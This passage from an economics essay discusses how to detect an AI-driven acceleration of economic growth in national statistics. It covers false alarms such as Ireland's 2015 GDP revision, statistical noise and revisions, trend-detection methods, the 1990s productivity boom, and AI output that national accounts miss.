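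Watching many individual countries raises the risk of false alarms, however. The world has about 200 countries, so a rule with a 1% chance of a false alarm per country each year would produce about two a year. An observer should choose the countries in advance, and they should be technologically advanced and large enough that one company or oilfield can't noticeably change total output. The United States is an obvious choice. China is harder to classify. Latham-Proença treats it as part of the leading group, but its output per head is still growing much faster than America's (5.3% a year between 2016 and 2024, compared with 1.9%).

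### Growth of 10% in a poorer country

China's faster growth is catch-up growth. A country at the technological frontier has to wait for new inventions, while a poorer one can also buy machines and copy methods that already exist elsewhere. The poorer country can therefore grow very quickly for decades without any new technology, so growth near 10% in such a country is not a sign of a singularity.

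Catch-up growth also tends to fade. If a country has a quarter of the leader's income per head and grows by 10% a year while the leader grows by 2%, it closes the gap in about 18 years and then has little left to copy. Growth usually slows well before that. In its April outlook, the IMF expected China's growth to fall from 5% in 2025 to 4% in 2027, partly because of a weak housing sector, a shrinking labour force, lower returns on investment and slower productivity growth.

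So growth of 6% in the United States, sustained for several years, would be much stronger evidence of AI-driven growth than 10% in a country with a fifth of its income. AI could eventually cause very fast growth in poorer countries too. In the central scenario above, their growth passes 12% by year 20, a decade after the leading economies reach that rate.

### Ireland and Guyana

National figures can also be very misleading. In July 2016, Ireland's Central Statistics Office (CSO) reported that real GDP had grown by 26.3% in 2015, up from a previous estimate of 7.8%. The revised figure would have passed Nordhaus's 20% threshold. An Irish government reply published by the Oireachtas (2016), Ireland's parliament, attributed the revision largely to a small number of multinational companies. Some had moved intellectual property to Ireland, so the income it earned became part of Irish GDP. Others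 had paid factories abroad to make goods that counted as Irish exports.

The problem was visible in other statistics by the next day. The CSO's press statement *Ireland's Economic Growth Figures* (2016) showed that employment had risen by only 2.6% and consumer spending by 4.5%. If machines had raised Irish output by a quarter, employment might not have risen much, but somebody should have been spending or investing the extra income in Ireland.

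Gross national product (GNP) leaves out profits that belong to foreign owners, so it should have removed most of the distortion, but *Significant GNP increase in 2015* (MerrionStreet, 2016), from the Irish government's news service, reported a rise of 18.7%. GNP still includes depreciation, the yearly loss in value of a company's assets, including patents and other intellectual property. When a multinational moves patents to Ireland, the part of the patents' earnings that covers their depreciation stays in Irish GNP, even though it doesn't benefit people in Ireland.

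The CSO responded by creating modified gross national income, which leaves out depreciation on relocated intellectual property and leased aircraft, as well as the income of companies that have moved only their headquarters to Ireland. *Modified Gross National Income at Current and Constant Market Prices*, published by the CSO, puts the deduction for intellectual property and research services at €5.1 billion in 2014 and €30.1 billion in 2015. After all the deductions, real income fell by 0.4% in 2015. The exact figure deserves some caution, because the same measure rose by 9.4% before adjusting for inflation, which implies an implausibly large rise in prices, but it clearly shows no 26% boom.

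Modified income could not have served as a live check in 2016, because the CSO first published it in 2017 and added an inflation-adjusted version only in 2019. It is available now and still needed to check Irish GDP. In March 2026 the CSO estimated that Irish GDP grew by 12.3% in 2025, and in July it revised the figure to 8.0%. The CSO's *Annual National Accounts Results for Year 2025* (2026) gives growth in modified income as 4.7%. Output rose by 14.5% in the industries that multinationals dominate and by 2.2% in the rest.

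AI companies could cause similar false alarms, since AI models are also intellectual property and their owners could move them to a country with lower taxes. National accounts can also understate a country's output, as when they leave out value created by chip designers who work there.

Guyana's growth was real, but it came from offshore oil, which the country began pumping at the end of 2019. Real GDP grew by more than 40% in 2020 and by more than 60% in 2022. Consumer spending and employment are less useful here than in Ireland, because oil money does reach the government and local businesses. The right series to read alongside total GDP is non-oil GDP, which fell in 2020 because of the pandemic.

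Guyana also shows that real growth can come from a single industry. A country that makes AI hardware could boom because foreigners are buying its chips, even if its own firms aren't replacing any workers with AI. To distinguish that from broad automation, an observer would need to exclude the booming industry and check whether the rest of the economy had also sped up.

### Total output, output per head, output per hour and TFP

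Of these measures, total real GDP is published soonest. The United States releases a first estimate about a month after each quarter ends. GDP also comes closest to the definition of a singularity, which is about output. But it rises when a country has more people, so a change in immigration can look like a change in growth. Output per head removes the effect of population growth and is published almost as soon, but it still depends on how many people have jobs and how long they work.

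Output per hour removes both. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes it every quarter, usually about a week after the first GDP estimate, because the calculation needs GDP data. The main series covers only nonfarm businesses. Leaving out government helps here, because statisticians measure much of government output by its cost, so better technology there may not raise measured output.

Output per hour can also show automation that doesn't appear in GDP. If machines replace a tenth of all working hours and GDP stays the same, output per hour rises by 11%. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, GDP in 2030 is 32% higher than it would have been without AI, while unemployment is 11.9% instead of 3.8%. If the labour force is the same size in both cases, output per worker is about 45% higher.

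Layoffs can produce a false alarm through another composition effect. Suppose half of all hours produce $100 of output each and the other half produce $40, for an average of $70. If a recession eliminates a fifth of the less productive hours, total output falls by almost 6%, but output per hour rises by nearly 5%, to about $73, even though nobody has become more productive. A rise in output per hour is therefore most convincing when total output is accelerating too. Output per hour would also become misleading near full automation, since it would approach infinity as hours approached zero, even if output were modest.

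TFP, which also removes the contribution of extra capital, is better for explaining an acceleration than for spotting one. It requires estimates of the capital stock, and errors in any of the other figures end up in TFP. The bureau's main TFP series is annual and appears months after the year ends. TFP can also remove part of the signal, because in many models a singularity happens through the accumulation of machines. In the final year of the extreme scenario, TFP grows less than half as fast as GDP.

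Output per hour in a large leading economy looks like the best main series for early warning, with total GDP beside it to catch the effect of layoffs. World output is more useful later, to confirm that the change has spread.

| Series | Best use | Main source of false alarms | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| US output per hour | Main signal | Layoffs in less productive jobs | Quarterly, after five or six weeks |
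| US real GDP | Check on output per hour | Population growth, swings in inventories | Quarterly, after about a month |
| US real GDP per head | Removing population growth | Changes in employment and hours | Quarterly, soon after GDP |
| US TFP | Explaining an acceleration | Errors in the data on output, hours or capital | Yearly, after several months |
| Modified national income or non-oil GDP | Checking a boom in a small country | Imperfect corrections | Usually yearly, after GDP |
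| World output, fixed weights at market rates | Confirming that faster growth has spread | Catch-up growth, wars, weak national data | In full twice a year, with revisions for a year or more |

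## Measuring acceleration and telling it from noise

Growth acceleration is easy to calculate from any of these series. If yₜ is the natural logarithm of the level in year t, gₜ the growth rate and aₜ the acceleration, then

gₜ = yₜ − yₜ₋₁

aₜ = gₜ − gₜ₋₁ = yₜ − 2yₜ₋₁ + yₜ₋₂

Each subtraction magnifies errors. Suppose an economy grows by 3% every year, but statisticians overestimate output by 0.5% in year 2 and get every other year right.

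| Year | Error in the level | Measured growth | Measured acceleration (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3.0% | 0 |
| 2 | +0.5% | 3.5% | +0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 2.5% | −1.0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3.0% | +0.5 |

Overestimating GDP in one year produces a false acceleration, then a false slowdown twice as large, then another false acceleration. If each year's level has an independent error with variance v, the error in growth has variance 2v, because growth depends on two levels. Acceleration depends on three levels and counts the middle one twice. Doubling an error quadruples its variance, so the error in acceleration has variance v + 4v + v = 6v. The standard deviation (the square root of the variance, a measure of the typical error) is therefore about 2.4 times as large for acceleration as for the level.

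Quarterly figures are worse, because converting them to annual rates multiplies their errors by four. Independent errors of 0.25% in the level become errors of about 1.4 percentage points in growth and 2.4 points in the change in growth.

In practice, errors in neighbouring periods often go the same way, so they partly cancel. Politano (2023) reported in *Comprehensive Revisions to US GDP Data Show a Larger Economy* that a revision that year raised the level of US GDP by 1.7%, but raised cumulative growth since the start of 2019 only from 5.6% to 6.3%. So 6v is a pessimistic estimate of measurement error. But growth would fluctuate from year to year even if statisticians measured it perfectly.

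### How large a rise would stand out

The size of those fluctuations depends heavily on the period. The standard deviation of annual US GDP growth was 4.7 percentage points from 1930 to 2025, a period that includes the Great Depression and the Second World War, according to DBnomics' *Gross domestic product*, a copy of the official US data. For 2012–25, the annual figures in FRED's *Real Gross Domestic Product* and related series imply a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, or 0.4 without 2020 and 2021. The world figures in Statista's *Growth of the global gross domestic product (GDP) from 1980 to 2023* imply 2.2 points for 2013–23, or 0.3 without those years. Goto, Jacobs and van Norden (2025), in *Data-Driven Learning About Trend Productivity Growth*, found a standard deviation of 1.5 to 1.6 points for annual growth in US output per hour.

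Suppose annual growth rates contain noise with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, independent from year to year. The difference between two adjacent n-year averages then has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √(2/n). To pass a one-sided 5% test, a rise has to be so large that noise alone would produce it less than 5% of the time, which means it has to exceed 1.645 standard deviations. For five-year averages, that is 1.645 × 1.5 × √(2/5), or about 1.6 points. The slope of a straight line fitted through n years of growth rates has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √(12/(n³ − n)).

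| Comparison | Rise needed to pass the test | Real rise that would pass four times in five |
|---|---|---|
| One year with the year before | 3.5 points | 5.3 points |
| Two adjacent five-year averages | 1.6 points | 2.4 points |
| Two adjacent ten-year averages | 1.1 points | 1.7 points |
| Trend over ten years | 0.27 points a year | 0.41 points a year |
| Trend over twenty years | 0.10 points a year | 0.14 points a year |

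The last column is more useful for planning. A real rise exactly as large as the threshold has only an even chance of passing, because noise is as likely to lower the measured rise as to increase it.

The thresholds are also somewhat too low, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Goto and colleagues' estimates imply a correlation of about 0.4 between cyclical productivity growth in one year and the next. That raises the threshold for five-year averages from 1.6 points to about 2.0.

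Acceleration would be much easier to detect in a calm decade. With noise of 0.4 points, as in the United States outside 2020 and 2021, growth would need to rise by only 0.07 points a year over ten years. But nobody knows in advance that a decade will be calm. The World Bank (2026) counts five global recessions since 1960, or about one every 13 years.

### How fast growth would be by then

These thresholds are high compared with the early accelerations in many growth models. The table below shows when each path would have a 50% chance of passing, still assuming 1.5 points of noise.

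| Path | Ten-year trend passes | Twenty-year trend passes |
|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus's simulated machine economy, starting at 5% growth | After about 37 years, with growth near 12% | After 20 years, with growth at 7.7% |
| Hyperbolic growth, g′ = g² | About 15 years before the singularity, with growth near 7% | About 24 years before, with growth just above 4% |
| Jones and Tonetti's main projection | Not within 50 years | Not within 50 years |

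The longer window warns earlier on both of the first two paths, because a slow acceleration takes a long time to rise above the noise and a ten-year window excludes the evidence from earlier decades. Jones and Tonetti's path accelerates so slowly that detecting the acceleration would take about 90 years of data.

Fast accelerations could be over before a ten-year window fills up, so they need a different test. One option is to compare a single year's growth with a long-run average. If that average is 2% and well established, growth has to reach about 4.5% in one year to pass. Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario, with 5.4% growth in the year to the start of 2030, would pass, and their extreme scenario would pass easily. Their modest scenario, at 2.4%, would not. On the six-year hyperbola that starts at 2%, growth reaches 4.5% less than three years before the singularity.

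So an observer needs both a long window for slow accelerations and a short one for fast ones. But even if noise were independent and trend growth never changed, the short-window test would give a false alarm about once every 20 years, and would be especially likely to do so after a recession.

### The rebound of 2021

In 2021 almost every measure of growth acceleration gave a false alarm, because output was recovering from the fall caused by the COVID-19 pandemic. According to Statista, world growth was 2.8% in 2019, −2.7% in 2020, 6.5% in 2021 and 3.5% in 2022. The acceleration in 2021 was 9.2 percentage points, more than twice the yearly rise in Korinek and colleagues' extreme AI scenario. A temporary fall in output has the same effect on measured acceleration as a one-year measurement error. The recovery counts twice because growth rises from negative to normal and then above normal.

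Averaging over five years doesn't necessarily fix this, because a recession can fall in one window and the rebound in the next, as happened in 2020 and 2021. World growth averaged 2.2% in 2016–20 and about 4.0% in 2021–25, using the IMF's later figures for 2024 and 2025. That 1.8-point difference would pass the 1.6-point test. The United States would pass too, with averages of about 1.5% and 3.3% based on FRED and, for 2020–24, FRED's *Real average of GDP and GDI*. (GDI, or gross domestic income, measures the same output by adding up incomes.)

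If the windows are instead 2013–19 and 2020–25, which puts the recession and the rebound in the same window, average world growth falls from 3.4% to 2.9%. Checking the level of output also works, because a rebound brings output back towards its old path, while a lasting acceleration takes it above that path and keeps widening the gap. World output in 2021 was only 3.6% above its 2019 level, whereas two years at the earlier average rate would have raised it by about 7%.

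Productivity can also have a delayed rebound. *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that recent US gains look more like the result of firms shedding workers they had kept through 2020 and 2021 than the effect of new technology. Shedding those workers would raise output per hour temporarily without changing its long-run growth rate.

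### Revisions

Anyone watching for acceleration in real time must also rely on early estimates. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) revises its first estimate of a quarter's GDP growth one month and two months after publishing it. BEA (2026) reports that the first and third estimates differed by an average of 0.52 percentage points between 2000 and 2024, and that these revisions have shrunk by more than half since 2010–14.

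Later revisions are larger, because tax records and full business surveys can take years to arrive. *Revisions to Gross Domestic Product, Gross Domestic Income, and Their Major Components* (Fixler, de Francisco and Schaaf, 2024) compared early estimates for 1999–2022 with the latest ones. Quarterly real growth differed by an average of 1.21 percentage points. Annual growth differed by 0.37 to 0.71 points, depending on the early estimate used. If revisions to neighbouring years are unrelated, the typical revision to the change in annual growth would be about 0.5 to 1 point, several times the yearly acceleration at the start of the slow growth paths.

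Fixler and colleagues consider the early GDP figures reliable, and for most purposes they are. Upward and downward revisions nearly cancel out, and the first estimate of growth in current-dollar GDP has the right sign 97% of the time. Acceleration is harder to measure reliably because it depends on small differences between growth rates.

A revision can also raise growth while reducing acceleration. In September 2024, BEA raised its estimate of growth from 1.9% to 2.5% for 2022 and from 2.5% to 2.9% for 2023 (Stars and Stripes, 2024), which reduced the acceleration between the two years from 0.6 points to 0.4. Even five-year averages can change, because one update can cover the whole period. The September 2026 update covered every quarter from the start of 2021 to the start of 2026, according to BEA's *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026).

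Productivity estimates also contain errors from the data on hours. *How large are long-term revisions to estimates of U.S. labor productivity growth?* (Glaser, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) found that five years of revisions changed quarterly growth in output per hour by an average of 1.64 points. Most of that change came from revisions to output, and revisions were larger in recessions. Annual figures are revised less, but Goto and colleagues' results still imply a typical revision of about one point between the first and latest estimates.

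Better data would solve only part of the problem, because observers mainly lack knowledge of what growth will do next. Goto and colleagues estimated that after all revisions to a given year's figure for output per hour, about two thirds of the original uncertainty about that year's trend remained, measured as variance. After another dozen years of data, only about a quarter remained.

### Methods for finding a change in trend

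Economists have several ways to separate a change in trend from noise, and all of them take time.

A moving average is the simplest way to smooth out noise, but it lags. A five-year average describes growth as it was about two years ago, and a ten-year average as it was four and a half years ago. If growth were rising by one percentage point a year, the five-year average would be two points too low. The average also jumps when an unusual year leaves the window. Average world growth over the latest five years rose from about 2.8% to 4.0% when 2025 replaced 2020, mainly because growth in 2020 had been so low.

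A Kalman filter uses all past years but gives more weight to recent ones. In its simplest form, it updates the estimated trend by a fixed fraction of each surprise:

new estimate = old estimate + λ × (latest growth − old estimate)

*Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) uses a λ of 0.115 for annual US productivity. With that value, the estimate takes almost six years to reflect half of a sudden rise in growth. It does worse when growth keeps rising, and would capture only about 1.5 points of a 5-point increase spread evenly over five years. A larger λ would make the estimate respond faster but also react more to noise, and the right value is hard to determine from the data.

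Structural-break tests look for a date at which average growth changed. An analyst splits the series at each possible date, calculates how much better two averages fit the data than one, and keeps the best split. The economists Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended this method to several breaks at unknown dates. Searching many dates makes it more likely that noise alone will produce an impressive split, so to count as evidence of a break, the difference between the two averages has to be about 50% larger than if the analyst had chosen the date in advance.

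Break tests are weakest at the end of the data, which is where an early warning would have to come from. Analysts usually require each segment to contain a minimum share of the observations, often 15%. With annual US data since 1947, that prevents the test from finding a break in roughly the last 12 years. Shorter segments rely on averages over only a few years, which are noisy.

Even old breaks in growth can be hard to confirm. US productivity growth slowed in the early 1970s and recovered in the mid-1990s, but Edge and colleagues' test for a single break in nonfarm business productivity gave a p-value of about 10%. A series with no break would give a result at least that strong about one time in ten. For a slightly broader business series, the p-value was about 1%. A single-break test is poorly suited to growth that falls and then recovers, because the early and late averages are similar.

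A regime-switching model assumes that trend growth moves between a few fixed rates, and it estimates the probability that the economy is in each regime. French (2001) argued that such a model suits TFP better than a Kalman filter does, because TFP's trend growth has changed rarely and by large amounts, as in 1973.

The best-known two-regime model of productivity growth is in Kahn and Rich's *Tracking Productivity in Real Time* (Federal Reserve Bank of New York, 2006). It has a high-growth regime of 2.9% a year and a low-growth regime of 1.3%. A simplified calculation shows why it takes years to tell them apart from productivity data alone. With yearly noise of 1.5 percentage points, growth of 2.9% is only about 1.8 times as likely in the high regime as in the low one. An analyst who initially gave the high regime a 10% chance would need about eight years of 2.9% growth to reach 90%.

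Kahn and Rich therefore added real pay and consumer spending, both per hour worked. Economic theory implies that both series share productivity's long-run trend, while much of their short-term noise is different. The model also uses hours worked to account for the business cycle. In an earlier version, they found that productivity data alone gave too little evidence to identify changes of regime.

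The answer still depends on which data series the model uses. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) fitted a similar model separately to labour productivity and to TFP. At the end of 2025, the probability of high growth was 57% using labour productivity and 21% using TFP.

A model with only two regimes is also poorly suited to detecting a singularity. If growth rose to 6% and kept climbing, the model would assign a high probability to its 2.9% regime and attribute the growth above that rate to a cyclical boom or noise. It would need another regime, or a trend that could keep rising, and past data can't show what growth rate to use for either.

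### The productivity boom of the 1990s

The clearest test of these methods is the acceleration in US productivity in the mid-1990s, when computers and the internet were spreading through the economy. Labour productivity growth averaged about 1.5% a year from 1973 to 1995, then close to 3% for about a decade. With hindsight, Kahn and Rich's model puts the change in 1997.

The first figures showed no acceleration. In early 1997, published productivity growth was 0.2% for 1995 and 0.7% for 1996, both below the earlier average. Edge and colleagues collected the figures available each January and the long-run forecasts economists published at about the same time.

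| Published early in | Productivity growth in 1996, as then measured | Long-run forecast, Congressional Budget Office | Long-run forecast, Council of Economic Advisers | Long-run forecast, Survey of Professional Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 0.7% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| 1998 | 1.3% | 1.5% | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| 1999 | 2.5% | 1.8% | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| 2000 | 2.7% | 2.3% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| 2001 | 2.5% | 2.7% | 2.3% | 2.5% |

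By 1999, revisions had more than tripled measured growth for 1996, but the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the president, had hardly changed its forecast. It made a large change in early 2000, after a major revision of the national accounts. Part of that revision came from new methods, which raised measured GDP growth by 0.4 percentage points a year for 1987–94 and by 0.2 points for 1995–98. By themselves, the new methods made the acceleration smaller, but they helped persuade economists that long-run growth was higher.

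The forecasters were being reasonable. Edge and colleagues found that their Kalman filter, using only the data available each January, produced estimates that closely matched the survey forecasts, including the dip in 1997 and the jump in 2000.

Kahn and Rich tested whether a better method would have found the boom sooner. With the data available each August, their model gave a distinct signal in 1998 and a conclusive one in 1999. Many economists still attributed the gains to the business cycle, and the view that the gains would last became generally accepted only during the 2001 recession, when productivity growth stayed fairly strong. The result is encouraging, but Kahn and Rich built the model after the boom, when they already knew that productivity growth had risen. When the San Francisco Fed limited its own model to data through 1997, high growth looked increasingly likely but far from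 certain, even though the model used revised figures that nobody had at the time.

Of the simpler tests, the one using five-year averages would have narrowly missed the boom, because a rise of about 1.5 points is just below its 1.6-point threshold. The ten-year test would have detected the boom, but the ten years after 1995 didn't end until 2005, when the boom was ending.

Economists were also slow to recognise the end of the high-growth period. From mid-2005, Kahn and Rich's model gave a rising probability of a return to low growth, mainly because real pay was growing slowly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics then revised pay growth upwards, and the probability fell. In November 2006, Kahn and Rich called the episode a "false alarm" and put the chance that the economy was in the low-growth regime below 5%.

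Later evidence suggests that the warning was more accurate than the correction. *Following the Trend*, a 2014 working paper by Antolin-Diaz, Drechsel and Petrella, concluded that US long-run growth had begun to slow before the Great Recession of 2007–09, mainly because of productivity. It also reported that the authors' model, which combines many economic series, can detect such shifts promptly from real-time data, but the paper too appeared after the slowdown had begun. Official estimates of the boom kept changing for even longer. The Congressional Budget Office first put underlying TFP growth in 1999 at 1.3%, and in 2021 it raised that estimate to at least 2.6%.

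## Where AI's output goes missing from the national accounts

National accounts leave out some of what AI produces, and the missing part may be growing quickly. This distorts measured acceleration only if the error in the growth rate changes over time. If statisticians miss 5% of output every year, measured GDP is too low, but its growth rate is right. If the missing share rises so that measured growth is half a percentage point too low every year, measured acceleration is still right.

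In symbols, let u be the logarithm of measured GDP minus the logarithm of true GDP. Then

measured growth = g + u′

measured acceleration = g′ + u″

The table shows roughly what statisticians would measure in an economy that really grows by 3% a year.

| Year | Measured growth if the gap stays at 5% | If it widens by half a point a year | If it starts at 0.25% and doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
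| 1 | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.75% |
| 2 | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 2.5% | 1.0% |

Only the last column shows a false slowdown. If the missing output is a small share m of GDP and grows k a year faster than the economy, measured growth is too low by about km and measured acceleration by about k²m. Missing output worth 0.5% of GDP that grows 60 percentage points faster than the economy lowers measured growth by 0.3 points and measured acceleration by 0.18 points a year. Missing output worth 5% of GDP that grows six points faster has the same effect on measured growth but only a tenth of the effect on measured acceleration. Small, fast-growing omissions are therefore the main concern, and several kinds of missing AI output fit this description.

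### Chips designed in America and sold abroad

American companies now spend about $400 billion a year on computing equipment, almost three times as much as in 2023, but this spending has added little to measured growth. The usual explanation, given in Furman's *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), is that companies import most of the equipment and imports don't add to GDP. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) argues that a large part of those imports is really American output.

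Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, owns no chip factories. It sends its designs to manufacturers abroad, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, and sells the finished chips to foreign server makers, which sell the servers to American data-centre owners. In Epoch AI's example, Nvidia pays $10,000 to have a chip made and sells it for $40,000, and the server maker charges the data-centre owner $50,000. Nvidia adds $30,000 of value and foreign companies add $20,000.

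| | What US accounts should show | What they do show |
|---|---|---|
| Spending by the data-centre owner | +$50,000 | +$50,000 |
| Exports | +$30,000 | 0 |
| Imports | −$50,000 | −$50,000 |
| Contribution to US GDP | +$30,000 | 0 |

Subtracting the full $50,000 would be correct if the accounts also recorded Nvidia's $30,000 as an export. Epoch AI looked for it in every category where it might plausibly appear:

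- Goods exports come from customs records, and the chips are already abroad when Nvidia sells them.
- Exports of intellectual property cover payments for designs, but TSMC doesn't pay Nvidia for its designs. Nvidia pays TSMC.
- Service exports don't apply because Nvidia is selling a physical product.
- "Merchanting" covers goods that a company buys and resells abroad, but only if their condition doesn't change. Nvidia buys bare pieces of silicon, and contractors package them into chips before it sells them.

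The BEA told Epoch AI that it has no data source for sales of this kind. The accounts do count Nvidia's spending on chip design as investment in research. Epoch AI compares this to counting the construction of a furniture factory but not the furniture.

Nobody can observe the missing exports directly, so Epoch AI uses the operating profit that Nvidia reports in the United States as a stand-in. By that measure, official figures have understated US growth by about 0.3 percentage points in recent quarters. The estimate may be too high, because some chips may enter the country at a price that excludes Nvidia's profit, or too low, because it leaves out some of Nvidia's American costs. Profit can also rise without any extra output. *High-Priced Chips in Warehouses* (Baker, 2026) attributes much of Nvidia's profit growth to higher prices, which a measure of real output should remove unless they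 reflect better chips.

If the understatement of GDP growth stayed at 0.3 points, measured acceleration would still be correct. But Epoch AI projects that the understatement will reach 1.78 points by the end of 2028 if Nvidia's profits keep growing exponentially. In that case, measured acceleration would be too low by an average of about 0.6 points a year. That would hide more than half of the acceleration in Korinek and colleagues' substantial AI scenario, where growth rises by about one point a year.

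The error would reverse if the boom faded. Even if Nvidia's profits only levelled off, the understatement would disappear and measured growth would rise by 0.3 points relative to true growth. An observer could mistake this rise for the start of an acceleration just as the AI industry was slowing down.

Other companies don't seem to add much to the problem. When Apple imports a phone from its foreign manufacturer and sells it to an American, the accounts count Apple's markup because the final sale takes place in the United States. When Apple sells phones abroad, a foreign subsidiary usually sends the markup back as a payment for intellectual property. Including the other large American chip designers barely changes Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI had an AI agent examine 414 industries, which found a gap of about $140 billion in semiconductors and roughly $4 billion everywhere else, though Epoch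 AI warns that the $4 billion figure isn't reliable.

Using world output instead doesn't help, because no country counts Nvidia's own contribution. Taiwan's statisticians correctly leave it out, since international rules have them count only what Nvidia pays Taiwanese companies, but the United States leaves it out too. Globes' *Israel’s GDP growth reflects fast-rising Nvidia revenue* (2026) shows that some of Nvidia's work is counted, since its networking division has become a major source of measured growth in Israel.

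Gross domestic income (GDI) includes the missing value, because it counts the wages, profits and taxes that Nvidia's work generates in the United States. But GDI was 0.9% lower than GDP in the first quarter of 2026, partly because people don't report all their income to the tax authorities. GDI is therefore a doubtful guide to the level of output, but tax evasion doesn't affect its growth rate if the amount is stable. If the Nvidia gap widened as Epoch AI projects, GDI would start to grow almost two percentage points a year faster than GDP, which would be easy to notice. However, good income data arrive later, so early GDI estimates are subject to larger revisions.

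Economists at Goldman Sachs also found a gap, using company revenues. They estimated that AI had raised US output by $160 billion, of which official GDP included only $45 billion (Lichtenberg, 2025, *AI has added $160 billion to ‘true GDP’ since 2022*). The difference is about 0.2 points of growth a year. They attributed the gap to the treatment of chips as intermediate inputs, which enter GDP only when somebody buys a finished product containing them. This explanation seems incomplete, since a server in a data centre is a finished product and the BEA counts it as investment.

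### AI that businesses buy as an input

The treatment of inputs matters more for AI services. If a law firm pays $1,000 for AI and charges a client $20,000, GDP counts only the $20,000, which already includes the $1,000. When the AI improves, GDP changes only if the law firm's measured output changes.

Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate how much AI the United States produces, regardless of who uses it. They start with the electricity that AI data centres use, work out how many hours the chips ran from the power needs of each type, and convert those hours into spending using hourly rental prices. This gives $37 billion in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025. Data on chip sales give similar results after allowing for the difference between American and worldwide coverage. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*,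 estimates that worldwide capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, close to Korinek and McKelvey's figure of 3.1 times for the United States.

They then adjust for quality. For AI in use, they track the price of the cheapest model at each level of performance on standard tests. The price per token (a word or part of a word) fell by about 97% a year. Models also gave answers about 2.2 times as long each year, so the price of a comparable answer fell by 94%. Spending 2.4 times as much at prices 94% lower buys about 39 times as much output. For training, they use an earlier estimate that the computation needed to reach a given performance falls by two thirds each year.

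| Yearly growth in the United States | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI computing | 145% | 142% |
| Physical computing | 212% | 214% |
| Output of AI in use, adjusted for quality | 3,798% | 3,754% |
| Training, adjusted for quality | 782% | 788% |
| All AI production, adjusted for quality | 2,290% | 2,271% |

Nobody outside the AI companies knows how they divide computing between training and use, so Korinek and McKelvey assume an equal split. They also assume that the companies' profit margins haven't changed much. But even large errors in these assumptions would leave growth in the hundreds of per cent.

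The implications of those numbers for GDP are much less certain. Korinek and McKelvey calculate, as an upper bound, that real GDP growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 percentage points higher in 2025 if all of the quality improvement had passed into final output.

A rough calculation shows how a sector this small could add so much. AI spending was about 0.3% of US GDP in 2024 and 0.7% in 2025. US real GDP is chain-weighted, which means it averages growth measured at the earlier year's prices with growth measured at the later year's prices. At 2024 prices, a 2,271% increase in AI output that starts at 0.3% of GDP adds about 7 points to GDP growth. At 2025 prices it adds only about 0.7 points, because AI had become so cheap. The average is just under 4. Most of the added GDP growth therefore comes from valuing 2025's AI output at 2024's prices, though few buyers would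 have paid those prices for nearly 24 times as much AI.

Korinek and McKelvey's quality adjustment depends on test scores, and they acknowledge that better scores may not mean equally large gains in economic value. The economics blog Conversable Economist likewise argues that extra speed and power may be worth a lot up to some point and little beyond it, so 2,000% more output need not be worth 2,000% more to users. For example, a lawyer who needs a routine contract gains nothing from a model's ability to prove theorems.

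Official statistics can't settle how much of the gain is real. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak of the BEA report in *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* (2026) that the detailed tables behind GDP have no product category for AI alone, and that the price indexes don't track AI products separately. They expect better price measurement to matter most for chips and servers. Much AI also reaches people inside other products, such as office software. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Carollo, Crane and colleagues note that software prices have risen, perhaps partly because of new AI features. If a subscription costs 10% more because it now includes a useful assistant, and the price index treats the whole increase as inflation, measured real output doesn't rise.

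Better technology can reduce measured output. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, give the example of a patient who gets reliable medical advice from a chatbot instead of visiting a clinic. The patient is no worse off, but the clinic loses a sale. GDP falls at first, though the clinic's staff may eventually produce something else.

### Investment that nobody records

To get much out of a major new technology, a company has to train people and redesign how they work, as well as buy the technology. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, point out that this effort creates a lasting asset, much as building a factory does, but that national accounts mostly don't count it as investment. While companies are building the asset, measured output is too low. Later, the asset helps them make things that the accounts do count, and measured productivity grows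 too fast.

In the example below, true growth rises from 2% to 5% in three years and stays there. Companies put a growing share of their effort into reorganising, then gradually return to ordinary production.

| Year | True growth | Unrecorded investment, as a share of true output | Measured growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 3% | 1% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 4% | 2% | 2.9% |
| 3 | 5% | 3% | 3.9% |
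| 4 | 5% | 3% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 5% | 2% | 6.1% |
| 6 | 5% | 1% | 6.1% |
| 7 | 5% | 1% | 5.0% |

Measured growth does not accelerate in year 1, although true growth has already started to rise. It then accelerates until year 5, two years after true growth has stopped rising, and overshoots true growth by more than a percentage point. Someone trying to detect a singularity would therefore get the warning late, and could for a while mistake a single rise to faster growth for growth that keeps rising. In year 7 companies are still reorganising, but measured growth is correct again because the share of effort they put into it isn't changing.

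In the later years, economists also can't subtract the contribution of unrecorded capital when they calculate total factor productivity (TFP), so the output from that capital looks like a gain in efficiency.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate the hidden investment from share prices. If investors value a company at much more than its recorded assets, the difference may reflect training and reorganisation that the accounts have missed. The researchers use the extra market value associated with each dollar of computers or software to infer how much hidden investment accompanied it. But share prices also reflect hopes about the future, so this method could greatly overestimate hidden capital during a bubble.

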